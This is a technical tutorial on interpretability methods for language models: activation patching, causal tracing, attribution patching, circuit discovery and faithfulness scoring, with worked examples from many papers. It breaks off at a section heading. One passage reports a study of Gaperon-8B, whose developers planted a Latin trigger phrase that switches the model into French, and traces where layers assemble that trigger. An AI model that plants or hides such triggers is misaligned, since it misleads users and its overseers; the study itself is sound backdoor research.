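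Gemma 4 31B judged the outputs on a scale from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues averaged the four possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, to detect shifts too small to change a whole-number rating. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a statistically reliable side effect, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random steering directions moved the scores by about 0.007. A second judge from another model family ranked the outputs similarly (a rank correlation of 0.93), though the two judges could share errors.

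Judged text is the only one of these measures that directly evaluates what a user would read, but it takes by far the most resources. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 responses per model, each with 67 scores, to cover just one steering layer per model. Repeating this at every layer would multiply the work by the number of layers, so an analyst may first compare layers with a next-token measure, which needs far fewer resources, and use judged text only for the few that remain.

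### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does this site affect the choice between two known answers? | Logit difference, with the two logits also shown separately | Changes to all other tokens; damage that merely lowers the wrong answer |
| Does it affect the choice when several answers are right? | Summed probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones | Effects near 0% and 100%; whether a change was common to both groups |
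| Has one particular output become more likely? | Log-probability of that output | Gains once the output is already near certain; which competitor lost |
| Does the model still answer correctly? | Accuracy, or the rate at which the top answer changes | Contributions too small to cross the threshold alone |
| Has the next-token prediction changed in any way? | KL(original‖new), with the reverse direction if new outputs are the concern; Jensen–Shannon divergence if a bounded value is needed | Whether the change was wanted; important tokens that remain rare |
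| How much of the clean behaviour does a patch restore? | Normalised recovery, averaging over prompts before dividing | Prompts on which the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ |
| Does the change persist through later layers? | Relative Euclidean distance and cosine similarity | Whether the output depends on the part that persists |
| Does steering disturb unrelated text? | Mean KL or perplexity on neutral text | Disruption on the task itself; changes limited to a few positions |
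| Does steering produce the intended behaviour in full responses? | Judged text over a range of strengths | Errors of the judge; behaviours that nobody chose to score |

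## Finding the layers that matter by activation patching

After choosing a measure, an analyst can use activation patching to find where in the network the difference between two prompts affects the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large patches, such as the whole residual stream at one token position, then moving to smaller ones. The result depends on the pair of prompts, the direction of the patch, and how many layers the analyst patches at once.

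### Building matched prompts

The two prompts should split into the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other. Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs for factual recall. One pair is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of", with the answers "baseball" and "football". The requirement rules out some experiments. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from missing, inserted, replaced and misspelled words, but its patching experiments cover only replacements and misspellings, because missing and inserted words change the token count.

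The model also has to perform the task on the clean prompt, or there is no behaviour to restore. Zhang and Nanda therefore discarded every sum the model got wrong before running their arithmetic experiments.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" to show that what patching traces depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer without moving the first two names, so patching traces which of the two names is the answer. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" leaves no repeated name, so patching traces how the model detects a repeated name. Replacing all three names makes patching trace every component that handles them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring, because these narrow down what each component tracks, and large changes for confirming a finished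 hypothesis.

The choice of corruption also affects what kind of mistake a patch produces. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), Gemma-2 2B had to infer a task, such as capitalising a word, from a few examples. When patches disrupted the rule but kept the example outputs capitalised, the model's wrong answers were still capitalised words. Patches that also disrupted the kind of output led to other tokens. An analyst who used only the second kind of patch could not separate the components that apply the rule from those that determine the form of the answer.

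### From the residual stream to single paths

The search usually goes as follows.

1. Run the model on both prompts, store the activations at every layer and position, and record the measure for each run.
2. Patch the residual stream at each layer and position in turn, and record the measure each time. This gives a grid of effects.
3. Where the grid shows an effect appearing, moving or fading, patch the attention output and the MLP output separately, and then individual heads.
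4. Patch single paths between the components that stand out.

The residual stream is the first place to patch because one patch to it tests everything earlier layers added at that position. Patching every layer and position still takes 480 patched runs per pair for a 48-layer model and a ten-token prompt. To save computation, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* patches only every fifth layer and the second-to-last one. This is enough to find a broad region, but it could miss an effect confined to a few layers.

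Results from a single pair of prompts may be unrepresentative, so analysts average over many pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters in words, patches layers, heads and MLP blocks at all positions and averages over prompt templates. If the templates differ in length, the fifth token may be part of a name in one and a verb in another, so it is safer to average over positions with the same role, such as the last token of the subject.

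An ordinary patch can affect every later component. In path patching, the analyst lets the change reach only one of them. Suppose component A adds $a$ to the residual stream, and a later component B receives the stream $x_B$. If A's output on the other prompt is $a'$, the analyst gives B the input

$$x_B' = x_B - a + a'$$

and leaves the inputs of all other components between A and B unchanged. This can separate two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly and B merely amplifies or dampens the effect. Ordinary patching gives the same picture for both, because changing either component changes the output.

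Path patching comes last because there are many more paths than components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 9,504 possible direct connections from a head in one layer to a head in a later layer. In large models, even patching every head separately may take too long, so analysts use fast approximations.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components in the same network.

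Suppose components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. In an AND circuit, C produces the answer only if A and B are both clean. In an OR circuit, one clean input is enough.

| | Clean into corrupted | Corrupted into clean |
|---|---|---|
| AND circuit | Only C restores the answer | A, B or C each breaks it |
| OR circuit | A, B or C each restores the answer | Only C breaks it |

Restoring only A in an AND circuit doesn't change the output because B is still corrupted, and corrupting only A in an OR circuit doesn't change it because B is still clean. An analyst who patches in only one direction could therefore miss A and B, two of the circuit's three components.

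Heimersheim and Nanda work through a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Corrupting either word, the head or the neuron breaks the answer, but among these, only restoring the neuron is enough by itself to recover it. The neuron's stored activation comes from a clean run in which the head had already copied "Nobel", so the head doesn't need to be restored too. For this reason, denoising tends to favour components late in a chain.

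A real model shows the same disagreement. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, which switches from English to French when the prompt contains a nine-token Latin phrase that its developers planted in its training data. The clean prompt contained the phrase, and the corrupted prompt had noise in place of its tokens. At layer 3, restoring the residual stream at the last token of the phrase recovered only 1% of the preference for French, yet corrupting it removed the preference completely. The last position was necessary but not sufficient, because attention heads in layers 3 to 7 still had to combine it with the other eight tokens. When Kulumba and colleagues restored all nine positions together, they recovered about 100% of the preference, starting at the first layer.

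OR circuits are also common. A model may contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, a form of self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda note that this compensation is usually incomplete, so noising the usual head still has an effect, but a smaller one than the head's normal contribution.

### The original causal tracing experiment

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a version of activation patching called causal tracing. They used one prompt instead of two, and corrupted it by adding random numbers to the embeddings, the starting vectors, of the subject's tokens. The numbers came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, so the method is also known as Gaussian noise corruption. The researchers then restored the clean activations one site at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

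Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, just under half of the loss. Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, in windows of neighbouring layers. At the same token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 points for attention outputs.

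To find which later components use the restored information, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last subject token again, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This pattern did not appear when they held the attention outputs instead. These results suggest that information about the subject has to pass through the middle MLP blocks before it can affect the answer. They are stronger evidence for the role of those blocks than the position of the peak is.

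### Gaussian noise or replaced tokens

Zhang and Nanda tested how much activation patching results depend on the method. They compared Gaussian noise with token replacement on five tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. In token replacement, the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence about a different subject. They patched activations only from the clean run into the corrupted run.

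| Task | Model | Noise compared with token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | Noise gave peaks 2 to 5 times as high in the middle MLP layers |
| Choosing between two names ("John gave a bottle of milk to") | GPT-2 small | The two methods detected different sets of heads |
| Completing a span of years with a later year | GPT-2 small | By logit difference, each method detected five helpful heads, three of them in common; noise also flagged three as harmful |
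| Completing the documentation of a Python function | A four-layer model without MLP blocks | Noise gave less consistent results, though both methods detected the same two main heads |
| Arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Token replacement gave peaks up to 4 times as sharp for addition and subtraction, and similar ones for multiplication |

On factual recall, noise produced a clear peak near layer 16 that was barely visible under token replacement, whichever measure was used. On arithmetic, token replacement produced the stronger peak, so noise does not inflate every peak, and no fixed correction would convert results from one method to the other.

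Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces activations that never occur on ordinary text, and they found some evidence of this in the task with two names. GPT-2 small has several heads, called name movers, that attend to a name from the final token and raise that name's logit. On clean prompts, these heads gave an average of 58% of their attention to the right name. Token replacement kept this pattern but swapped the two names. Under noise, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Another group of heads normally determines which name the name movers attend to. Restoring that group recovered 104% of the logit difference under token replacement but only 49% under noise, apparently because noise had disrupted other inputs to the name movers as well.

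The strength of the noise is also hard to choose. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. More noise may stop the model from producing sensible text. Kulumba and colleagues found that the standard amount made Gaperon-8B produce repeated characters, fragments of code or similar meaningless output in 6 of 10 test cases.

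Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with a gentler corruption, replacing the trigger's tokens with common English words such as "the" and "of". At layers 7, 15 and 31, recovery with common words was within about 3 percentage points of recovery with noise. At layer 3, it was 47% with common words and 1% with noise. They explain that noise at the other trigger positions gave the heads in layers 4 to 7 unusable inputs, so these heads could not build on the restored activation. They conclude that the structure of their result does not depend on the corruption. This holds for the late layers, but the halfway point of the recovery was near layer 3 with common words and around layers 4 and 5 with noise, a substantial difference for an analyst asking where the model assembles the trigger.

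The evidence supports Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to replace tokens rather than add noise, unless no suitable replacement exists or the tokens cannot be aligned. The choice of replacement still affects the results, as they found when they varied which names to change.

Changing only the second "John" detected three of the four heads that direct the name movers, but at most one of the three name movers. Changing the first two names to unrelated ones and keeping the second "John" detected all three name movers under most combinations of corruption and measure, but none of the heads that direct them. Each experiment found one half of a mechanism that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped in detail. Without their map, a researcher who ran only one of the experiments could have mistaken that half for the whole mechanism.

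### How the measure changes the result

Zhang and Nanda also compared two measures on the same patches. In GPT-2 XL, they patched MLP outputs at every token of the subject and added up the effects over all layers. With token replacement, the total at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the logit difference. With Gaussian noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for the logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect on the logit difference.

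Meng and colleagues measured probability, which exaggerates effects in the middle of its range. A site that brings the answer's probability into this range therefore looks more important than several sites that each contribute a little. This makes their conclusion that the model processes the fact specifically at the last subject token less secure than their conclusion about depth.

The harmful head that probability missed in GPT-2 small is one of two that lower the logit of the right name in the two-name task. Zhang and Nanda refer to them as 10.7 and 11.10, meaning head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, counting from zero. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. By probability, the mean was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so a harmful head needed an effect below

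$$0.003 - 2\times 0.015 = -0.027$$

The corrupted prompt gave the right name an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could have an effect below −0.03. For head 11.10 to count as detected, patching it would have had to lower the probability below 0.003. Its measured effect was −0.022, so it was not detected.

Under Gaussian noise, the right name kept a probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and probability detected both heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right name's probability was only 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, though the logit difference could still detect them. A corruption that removes the right answer almost completely is therefore a good starting point for finding helpful components by probability, but it makes harmful ones nearly impossible to find that way.

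### Single layers and windows of layers

Restoring the MLP output of one layer often has little effect, so Meng and colleagues restored windows of layers together. To test how this affects the result, Zhang and Nanda also restored each layer alone and added up the separate effects over the same windows. If the layers contributed independently, the joint effect would equal the sum. With the original combination of Gaussian noise and probability, the joint effect peaked at 1.40 times the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 layers and 1.59 times for 10. Patching the layers one at a time showed only a weak peak at layer 15.

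Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring several layers may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them, or that the layers may perform a computation together that none can perform alone. Some of the gap could also arise because probability is a curved function of the logit. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 5%, and each of three layers adds 1 to its logit. Restoring any one layer raises the probability by 7.5 points, so the three separate effects sum to 22.5 points. Restoring all three together adds 3 to the logit and raises the probability by 46.4 points, about twice that sum, even though the layers don't interact. Curvature is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda found that joint restoration typically gave a peak at least 20% higher across the combinations of measure, corruption and window size they tried.

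*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found attention and MLP layers working together when it traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the attention output of layer 0 together with the MLP outputs of layers 1 to 8 recovered 0.943 of the effect, about the same as restoring the whole early block (0.936). Either part alone recovered less, so a search that tried only single components would have understated both.

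Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and patching windows of adjacent layers only if the single-layer effects are small. If a window is used, the reported result should include its width.

### Repeating the search on newer models

Several groups have repeated causal tracing of facts on models released since GPT-2. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP blocks at the last subject token had a strong effect, as in the original experiment. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model derived from the same base, the strong effect came from restoring early attention outputs instead. Choe and colleagues concluded that Qwen models recall facts mainly through early attention.

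Their second experiment gave a different result. They restored the residual stream but kept one kind of component corrupted in the layers where its effects had been most concentrated, and measured how much of the restoring effect this removed.

| Model | Removed by keeping attention corrupted | Removed by keeping MLP blocks corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
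| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

The MLP blocks mattered most by this test in all four models, including the two with strong effects in early attention. Choe and colleagues argue that information can bypass a corrupted attention layer. To check, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions fitted the subject. Blocking early attention this way did substantial damage in the Qwen models, but also in LLaMA-3.2-3B, where restoration had suggested that the MLP blocks mattered most.

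The evidence that Qwen uses a different mechanism is therefore mixed. Since the noise covers every token of the subject, early attention may matter only because it gathers information from the name's tokens at the last position, with the MLP blocks then supplying the fact. This would fit both the strong effect of restoring attention and the large losses from corrupting the MLP blocks.

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) later found a smaller difference. They traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Dream-7B was initialized from Qwen2.5's weights. In all four models, the main early site was in the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also showed a secondary early attention effect. Restoring a single MLP or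 attention layer had too little effect, so Park and Jo restored windows of ten layers.

Park and Jo also split each model's facts into thirds by the model's confidence in the right answer. The peak stayed in the same place in every group, but its height varied. In Llama, restoring the site recovered 73% of the lost probability for the lowest-confidence third and 86% for the highest-confidence third. In LLaDA, the figures were 18% and 31%. The diffusion models had lower peaks even among facts of similar confidence, which they take as a sign that recall in these models is more spread out.

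*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used a fast approximation to patching and likewise found an early site at the subject and a late site at the final token in every language model it tested. In LLaVA-style models, which add image input to a language model, it found only the late site.

The early site thus also appears in models several times the size of GPT-2 XL and in models trained with a different method. However, Choe and colleagues and Park and Jo both corrupted the subject with Gaussian noise, as in the original experiment. Token replacement flattened the peak in GPT-2 XL, and these results do not show whether it would do the same in the other models.

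### Reading a layer-by-position plot

Analysts usually show the results as a grid, with token positions on one axis, layers on the other, and colour showing the size of the effect. Some of the pattern comes from the transformer's architecture and appears in every task. Patching has no effect at positions before the first differing token, because the two runs have identical activations there. If the prompts differ in only one token, restoring the residual stream at that token's position before the first layer restores the entire input, so the effect is 100%. Restoring the final position after the last layer also gives 100%, because the prediction depends only on that activation.

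The results in between are the informative ones. The hypothetical numbers below are for a fact about a multi-token subject in a 48-layer model. Each is the share of the logit difference that returns when the analyst restores the residual stream in a corrupted run.

| Depth | Earlier subject tokens | Last subject token | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0 |
| After layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0 |
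| After layer 20 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| After layer 30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| After layer 48 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first ten layers, the effect moves to the last subject token as attention heads gather the parts of the name there. Between layers 20 and 30, other heads carry the information to the final token. After that, the effect of restoring the subject's position fades because the final token already has the information. The effect at the last subject token peaks at layer 20 but barely changes over the layers just before it. In a residual stream plot, the layers that move information are the ones where the values change. A high value may only mean that the information is present and still in use.

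The flat stretch between layers 10 and 20 can also be misleading, because the MLP blocks there might turn "Eiffel Tower" into "located in Paris" without any change in the plot. Restoring the stream before that step works because the blocks then process the restored input, and restoring the stream afterwards works because it already contains the result. To detect the step, the analyst has to patch the MLP outputs themselves or hold them at their corrupted values, as Meng and colleagues did.

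Plots of single components can be hard to interpret. Zhang and Nanda disregard the large effects in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL because the first MLP block strongly influences GPT-2 models in any task. Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring MLP outputs in layers 5 to 30 of Gaperon-8B made the result 5% to 20% worse. They attribute this to a mismatch between one clean component and its corrupted surroundings, rather than concluding that these blocks suppress French. They also found no attention head in layers 3 to 6 with an effect above about 3%, although the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%, so a plot without a peak may mean that many components each contribute a little.

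Comparing positions can be more informative than looking for the largest effect. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters prepare a rhyme. In one pair, a line of verse ended in "dark" or "night", and the patch made the next line end in "light". Patching at the last word of the line worked only in models with at least 4 billion parameters, and the largest effect rose from 0.48 at that size to 0.74 at 32 billion. Several of the paper's examples are patches at layers 0 to 2, where replacing the activation is almost the same as replacing the word, so these successes show little more than that the model rhymes with the word it is given. Patching at the line break had no effect distinguishable from noise at any size, which is more interesting because it counts against the idea that the models store the planned rhyme there. With only five pairs of lines,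 the 95% interval for the largest model runs from 0.55 to 0.93, so the results are too imprecise to distinguish layers with similar effects.

A peak shows that the patched activation carries enough of the difference between the two prompts to change the answer. It doesn't show that the layer stores the fact, since the information may only be passing through. Nor does it show that other sites are unimportant, since patching one site of an AND circuit may have no effect unless the others are patched too. To check whether a patch's effect depends on the specific content it carries, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeats each head patch with two controls. One takes the activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads at the same positions. The paper attributes the effect to the proposed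 heads only if the original patch restores more of the behaviour than either control.

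## Screening many components and scoring the selected set

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, or run of the model, for each component or connection on every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. Analysts therefore estimate all the effects first, then patch only the most promising components. Finally, they test whether the components they kept together reproduce the model's behaviour.

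### Estimating every patch at once

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposes replacing the patched run with a linear estimate. If an activation is $a$ in the current run and $a'$ in the run that supplies the patch, and $M$ is the measure, then

$$\text{effect} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The last factor is the gradient, the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 in the current run and 5 in the other, and the logit difference rises by 0.4 per unit of activation. The estimated effect of the patch is $(5-2)\times 0.4 = 1.2$. For a head, whose output is a vector, the analyst multiplies the change in each entry by its gradient and adds the products.

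One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the activations. One backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients in training, gives the gradient for every activation in the network. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole estimate takes about as much as four, however many components there are. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda puts the reduction in compute at a factor of about 30,000.

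The same method works for connections, where it is called edge attribution patching. The analyst multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input.

A linear estimate is most accurate for small changes. On the task of choosing between two names in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimate agreed well with real patches for the outputs of attention heads, but poorly for the first MLP block and the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream is a large change, and normalisation makes the response even less linear. Kramár and colleagues also doubt that the estimate is accurate for whole layers and suggest ordinary patching for them. An analyst comparing layers can usually run real patches, since a model has far fewer layers than heads or neurons.

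### Saturation and cancellation

The gradient describes only what happens near the current activation, and changes in attention heads often go beyond that range. A head scores each position by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. With two positions, the weight on the first is $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the first position's score minus the second's.

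Suppose the logit difference is $4\sigma(s)$, and that $s$ is 6 in the current run and −2 in the other. The real effect of patching $s$ is

$$4\sigma(-2) - 4\sigma(6) = 0.48 - 3.99 = -3.51$$

The curve is almost flat at $s=6$, where the gradient is only 0.0099, so the estimate is $-8\times 0.0099 = -0.08$. This makes a patch that removes most of the logit difference look irrelevant. In the opposite direction, the gradient at $s=-2$ is 0.42 and the estimate is 3.36, close to the true 3.51. Whether the screen finds the component can therefore depend on the direction of the patch.

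Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the example, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The logit difference changes by 4 per unit of weight, so the corrected estimate is −3.51. This estimate is exact because everything after the softmax is linear in the example, which is not true of a real model.

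*Have Faith in Faithfulness* borrows another correction, integrated gradients, from research on which input words affect a prediction. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts' token embeddings. Writing $x$ for the embeddings of the current prompt and $x'$ for those of the other,

$$\text{effect} \approx (a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{\,x' + \frac{k}{m}(x-x')}$$

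*Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses $m=5$. If $s$ in the example changed linearly as the embeddings blended, the five gradients would average 0.389 and the estimate would be −3.11.

Integrated gradients also make it possible to screen with KL divergence, because the gradients at the blended inputs are not zero. Plain attribution patching from the clean run would give every component a score of zero. Before any patch, KL is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every activation.

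The estimate can also fail when a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is −1.98, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

For this case Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a single later layer in a 24-layer model carries the whole indirect effect. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 2, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.02. Dividing the sum by 23, because the component's own layer contributes nothing, gives about 0.11, which is still too low but five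 times the plain estimate.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Computation per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Too many components to patch one by one | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Recomputing the softmax | Saturated attention | Less than two further forward passes |
| GradDrop | Direct and indirect effects that cancel | One backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the analyst reuses intermediate results |
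| Integrated gradients with five steps | Flat regions at the current input; KL as the measure | Gradients at five inputs instead of one |

AtP\*, the full method of Kramár and colleagues, combines the softmax correction with GradDrop. They tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest real effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching random subsets of components, and AtP\* generally improved on it. The advantage shrank somewhat but persisted when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text.

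GradDrop helped less when averaging over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. The AtP* paper therefore recommends the full method for a single pair. For many pairs, it recommends only the softmax correction for attention components and no correction for neurons.

### Finding what the screen missed

If a screen gives an unimportant component a high score, the analyst will discover the error on actually patching that component. But the analyst never patches an important component that scores low, so that error goes unnoticed.

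Kramár and colleagues offer a check for the second kind. After setting aside the top-ranked components, the analyst patches random subsets of the rest. For each component, the analyst then compares the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the screen could have missed. The limit is less reliable where components compensate for each other, because the calculation treats effects as roughly additive.

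The scores are better for ranking than for measuring effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an $R^2$ of only about 0.27 between estimated and real effects on the task of completing a Python function's documentation. Edge attribution patching still recovered known sets of connections better than a slower method that uses real patches, because, according to the paper, ranking matters more than accurate effect sizes. Any reported figure for how much a particular head contributes should come from a real patch.

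### Deciding which connections to keep

A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for a circuit by deleting connections from the full model. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the algorithm's steps.

1. Choose a threshold $\tau$, start with every connection in place, and work backwards from the output.
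2. At each component, replace one incoming activation with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Compare the new output with the full model's, usually by KL divergence.
4. If the change is smaller than $\tau$, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it and test the next one.

Writing $p$ for the full model's output and $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ for the reduced model's output before and after a deletion, the rule is to delete if

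$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}) - \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{old}}) < \tau$$

On the task of completing a span of years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Earlier manual work had found all 68, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that they covered all five component types in the known circuit.

A lower threshold $\tau$ keeps more connections, as *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) notes. That paper used $\tau = 0.03$ to look for the two-name circuit in small models trained on children's stories. ACDC is slow because it runs a real patch for each test. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found that ACDC often took hours to produce one circuit and recovered the known circuits no better than faster methods did.

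*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) points out that the order of the tests also affects which circuit ACDC finds. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, ACDC deletes the first one it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. Testing them in the other order gives a different circuit with the same behaviour.

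Top-k selection is simpler. The analyst scores every connection once, by attribution patching or real patches, and keeps the $k$ with the highest scores. The analyst can reuse the scores for any $k$, which makes it easy to produce circuits of many sizes. However, the top $k$ connections may not join up. A head with no incoming connections in the circuit receives only corrupted inputs, which is equivalent to leaving it out, so the analyst removes it.

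Such gaps can leave a circuit empty. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* used plain edge attribution patching to select connections in GPT-2 small for the task of matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. When it selected 100 or 200 connections, none remained after it removed the unconnected parts. When it selected 1,000, 807 remained, compared with 916 when it used integrated gradients. The paper selected these connections with a greedy search because that gave better circuits than simple top-k selection, but even this search could not make up for poor scores.

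### Faithfulness and harmful components

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as before when the analyst ablates everything outside it. The usual test runs the model on the clean prompts, replaces all activations outside the circuit $C$ with values from the corrupted prompts, and computes

$$f(C) = \frac{M(C) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. This is the normalised recovery of a patch applied to a whole set of components, so it has the same trouble with small denominators.

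A circuit that leaves out components that make the right answer less likely can score higher than the full model, which scores 1. Suppose four components contribute independently to a logit difference of 3. A adds 3, B adds 2, C subtracts 2.5 and D adds 0.5, and ablating all four reduces the difference to 0. An analyst can rank them by signed effect, which puts C last, or by absolute effect, which puts C second.

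| Number kept | By signed effect | Faithfulness | By absolute effect | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | A, B | 1.67 | A, C | 0.17 |
| 3 | A, B, D | 1.83 | A, B, C | 0.83 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 | All | 1.00 |

Signed ranking suits an analyst who wants a small circuit that performs the task well, while absolute ranking suits one who wants to explain what the full model does, including the components that hurt its performance. Judging either ranking at a single circuit size can mislead. In this example, component A alone scores a perfect 1.00, although it leaves out two large effects that nearly cancel.

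The same choice arises with a threshold. If the rule is to delete any component whose removal lowers the logit difference by less than $\tau$, it deletes C immediately, because removing C raises the logit difference. A threshold on KL keeps C because KL counts changes in either direction.

Using KL does not guarantee that the search keeps harmful components, though. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that ACDC tends to miss the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit. This may be because, once ACDC has deleted many slightly helpful connections, the reduced model favours the right answer less than the full model does. Deleting a harmful connection may then bring the output back towards the original, which lowers KL, so ACDC discards the connection.

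Real circuits can score as far from 1 as those in the example. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) selected features (learned directions in the activations) by absolute effect. One circuit in Pythia-70M had a faithfulness of 3.48, and one in a Gemma model had 0.07. Lowering the threshold to admit more features brought the score closer to 1, but slowly, and the score sometimes moved away again.

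*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared scoring methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Integrated gradients gave circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. On the two-name task, with logit difference as the measure, faithfulness stayed at about 0.6 for both methods, while circuits built from real patches quickly passed 0.8. With KL as the measure, integrated gradients did not have this problem. They also gave a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections on a task about categories ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), where circuits built from real patches were less faithful. The paper cautions that this circuit might have scored well by leaving out harmful heads.

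Many papers instead measure a new circuit's overlap with one that researchers found by hand, but overlap is a poor substitute for faithfulness. In the same study, the circuits for the category task and for naming a capital's country had a node overlap of 0.58, the share of their combined components found in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of the behaviour on the capital task, but the capital circuit recovered only 20% on the category task.

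Circuits found by hand are not a reliable reference. The hand-found circuit for completing Python documentation includes two first-layer heads that ACDC's developers later judged irrelevant to the task, after running several methods and inspecting the heads.

### How the ablation method changes the score

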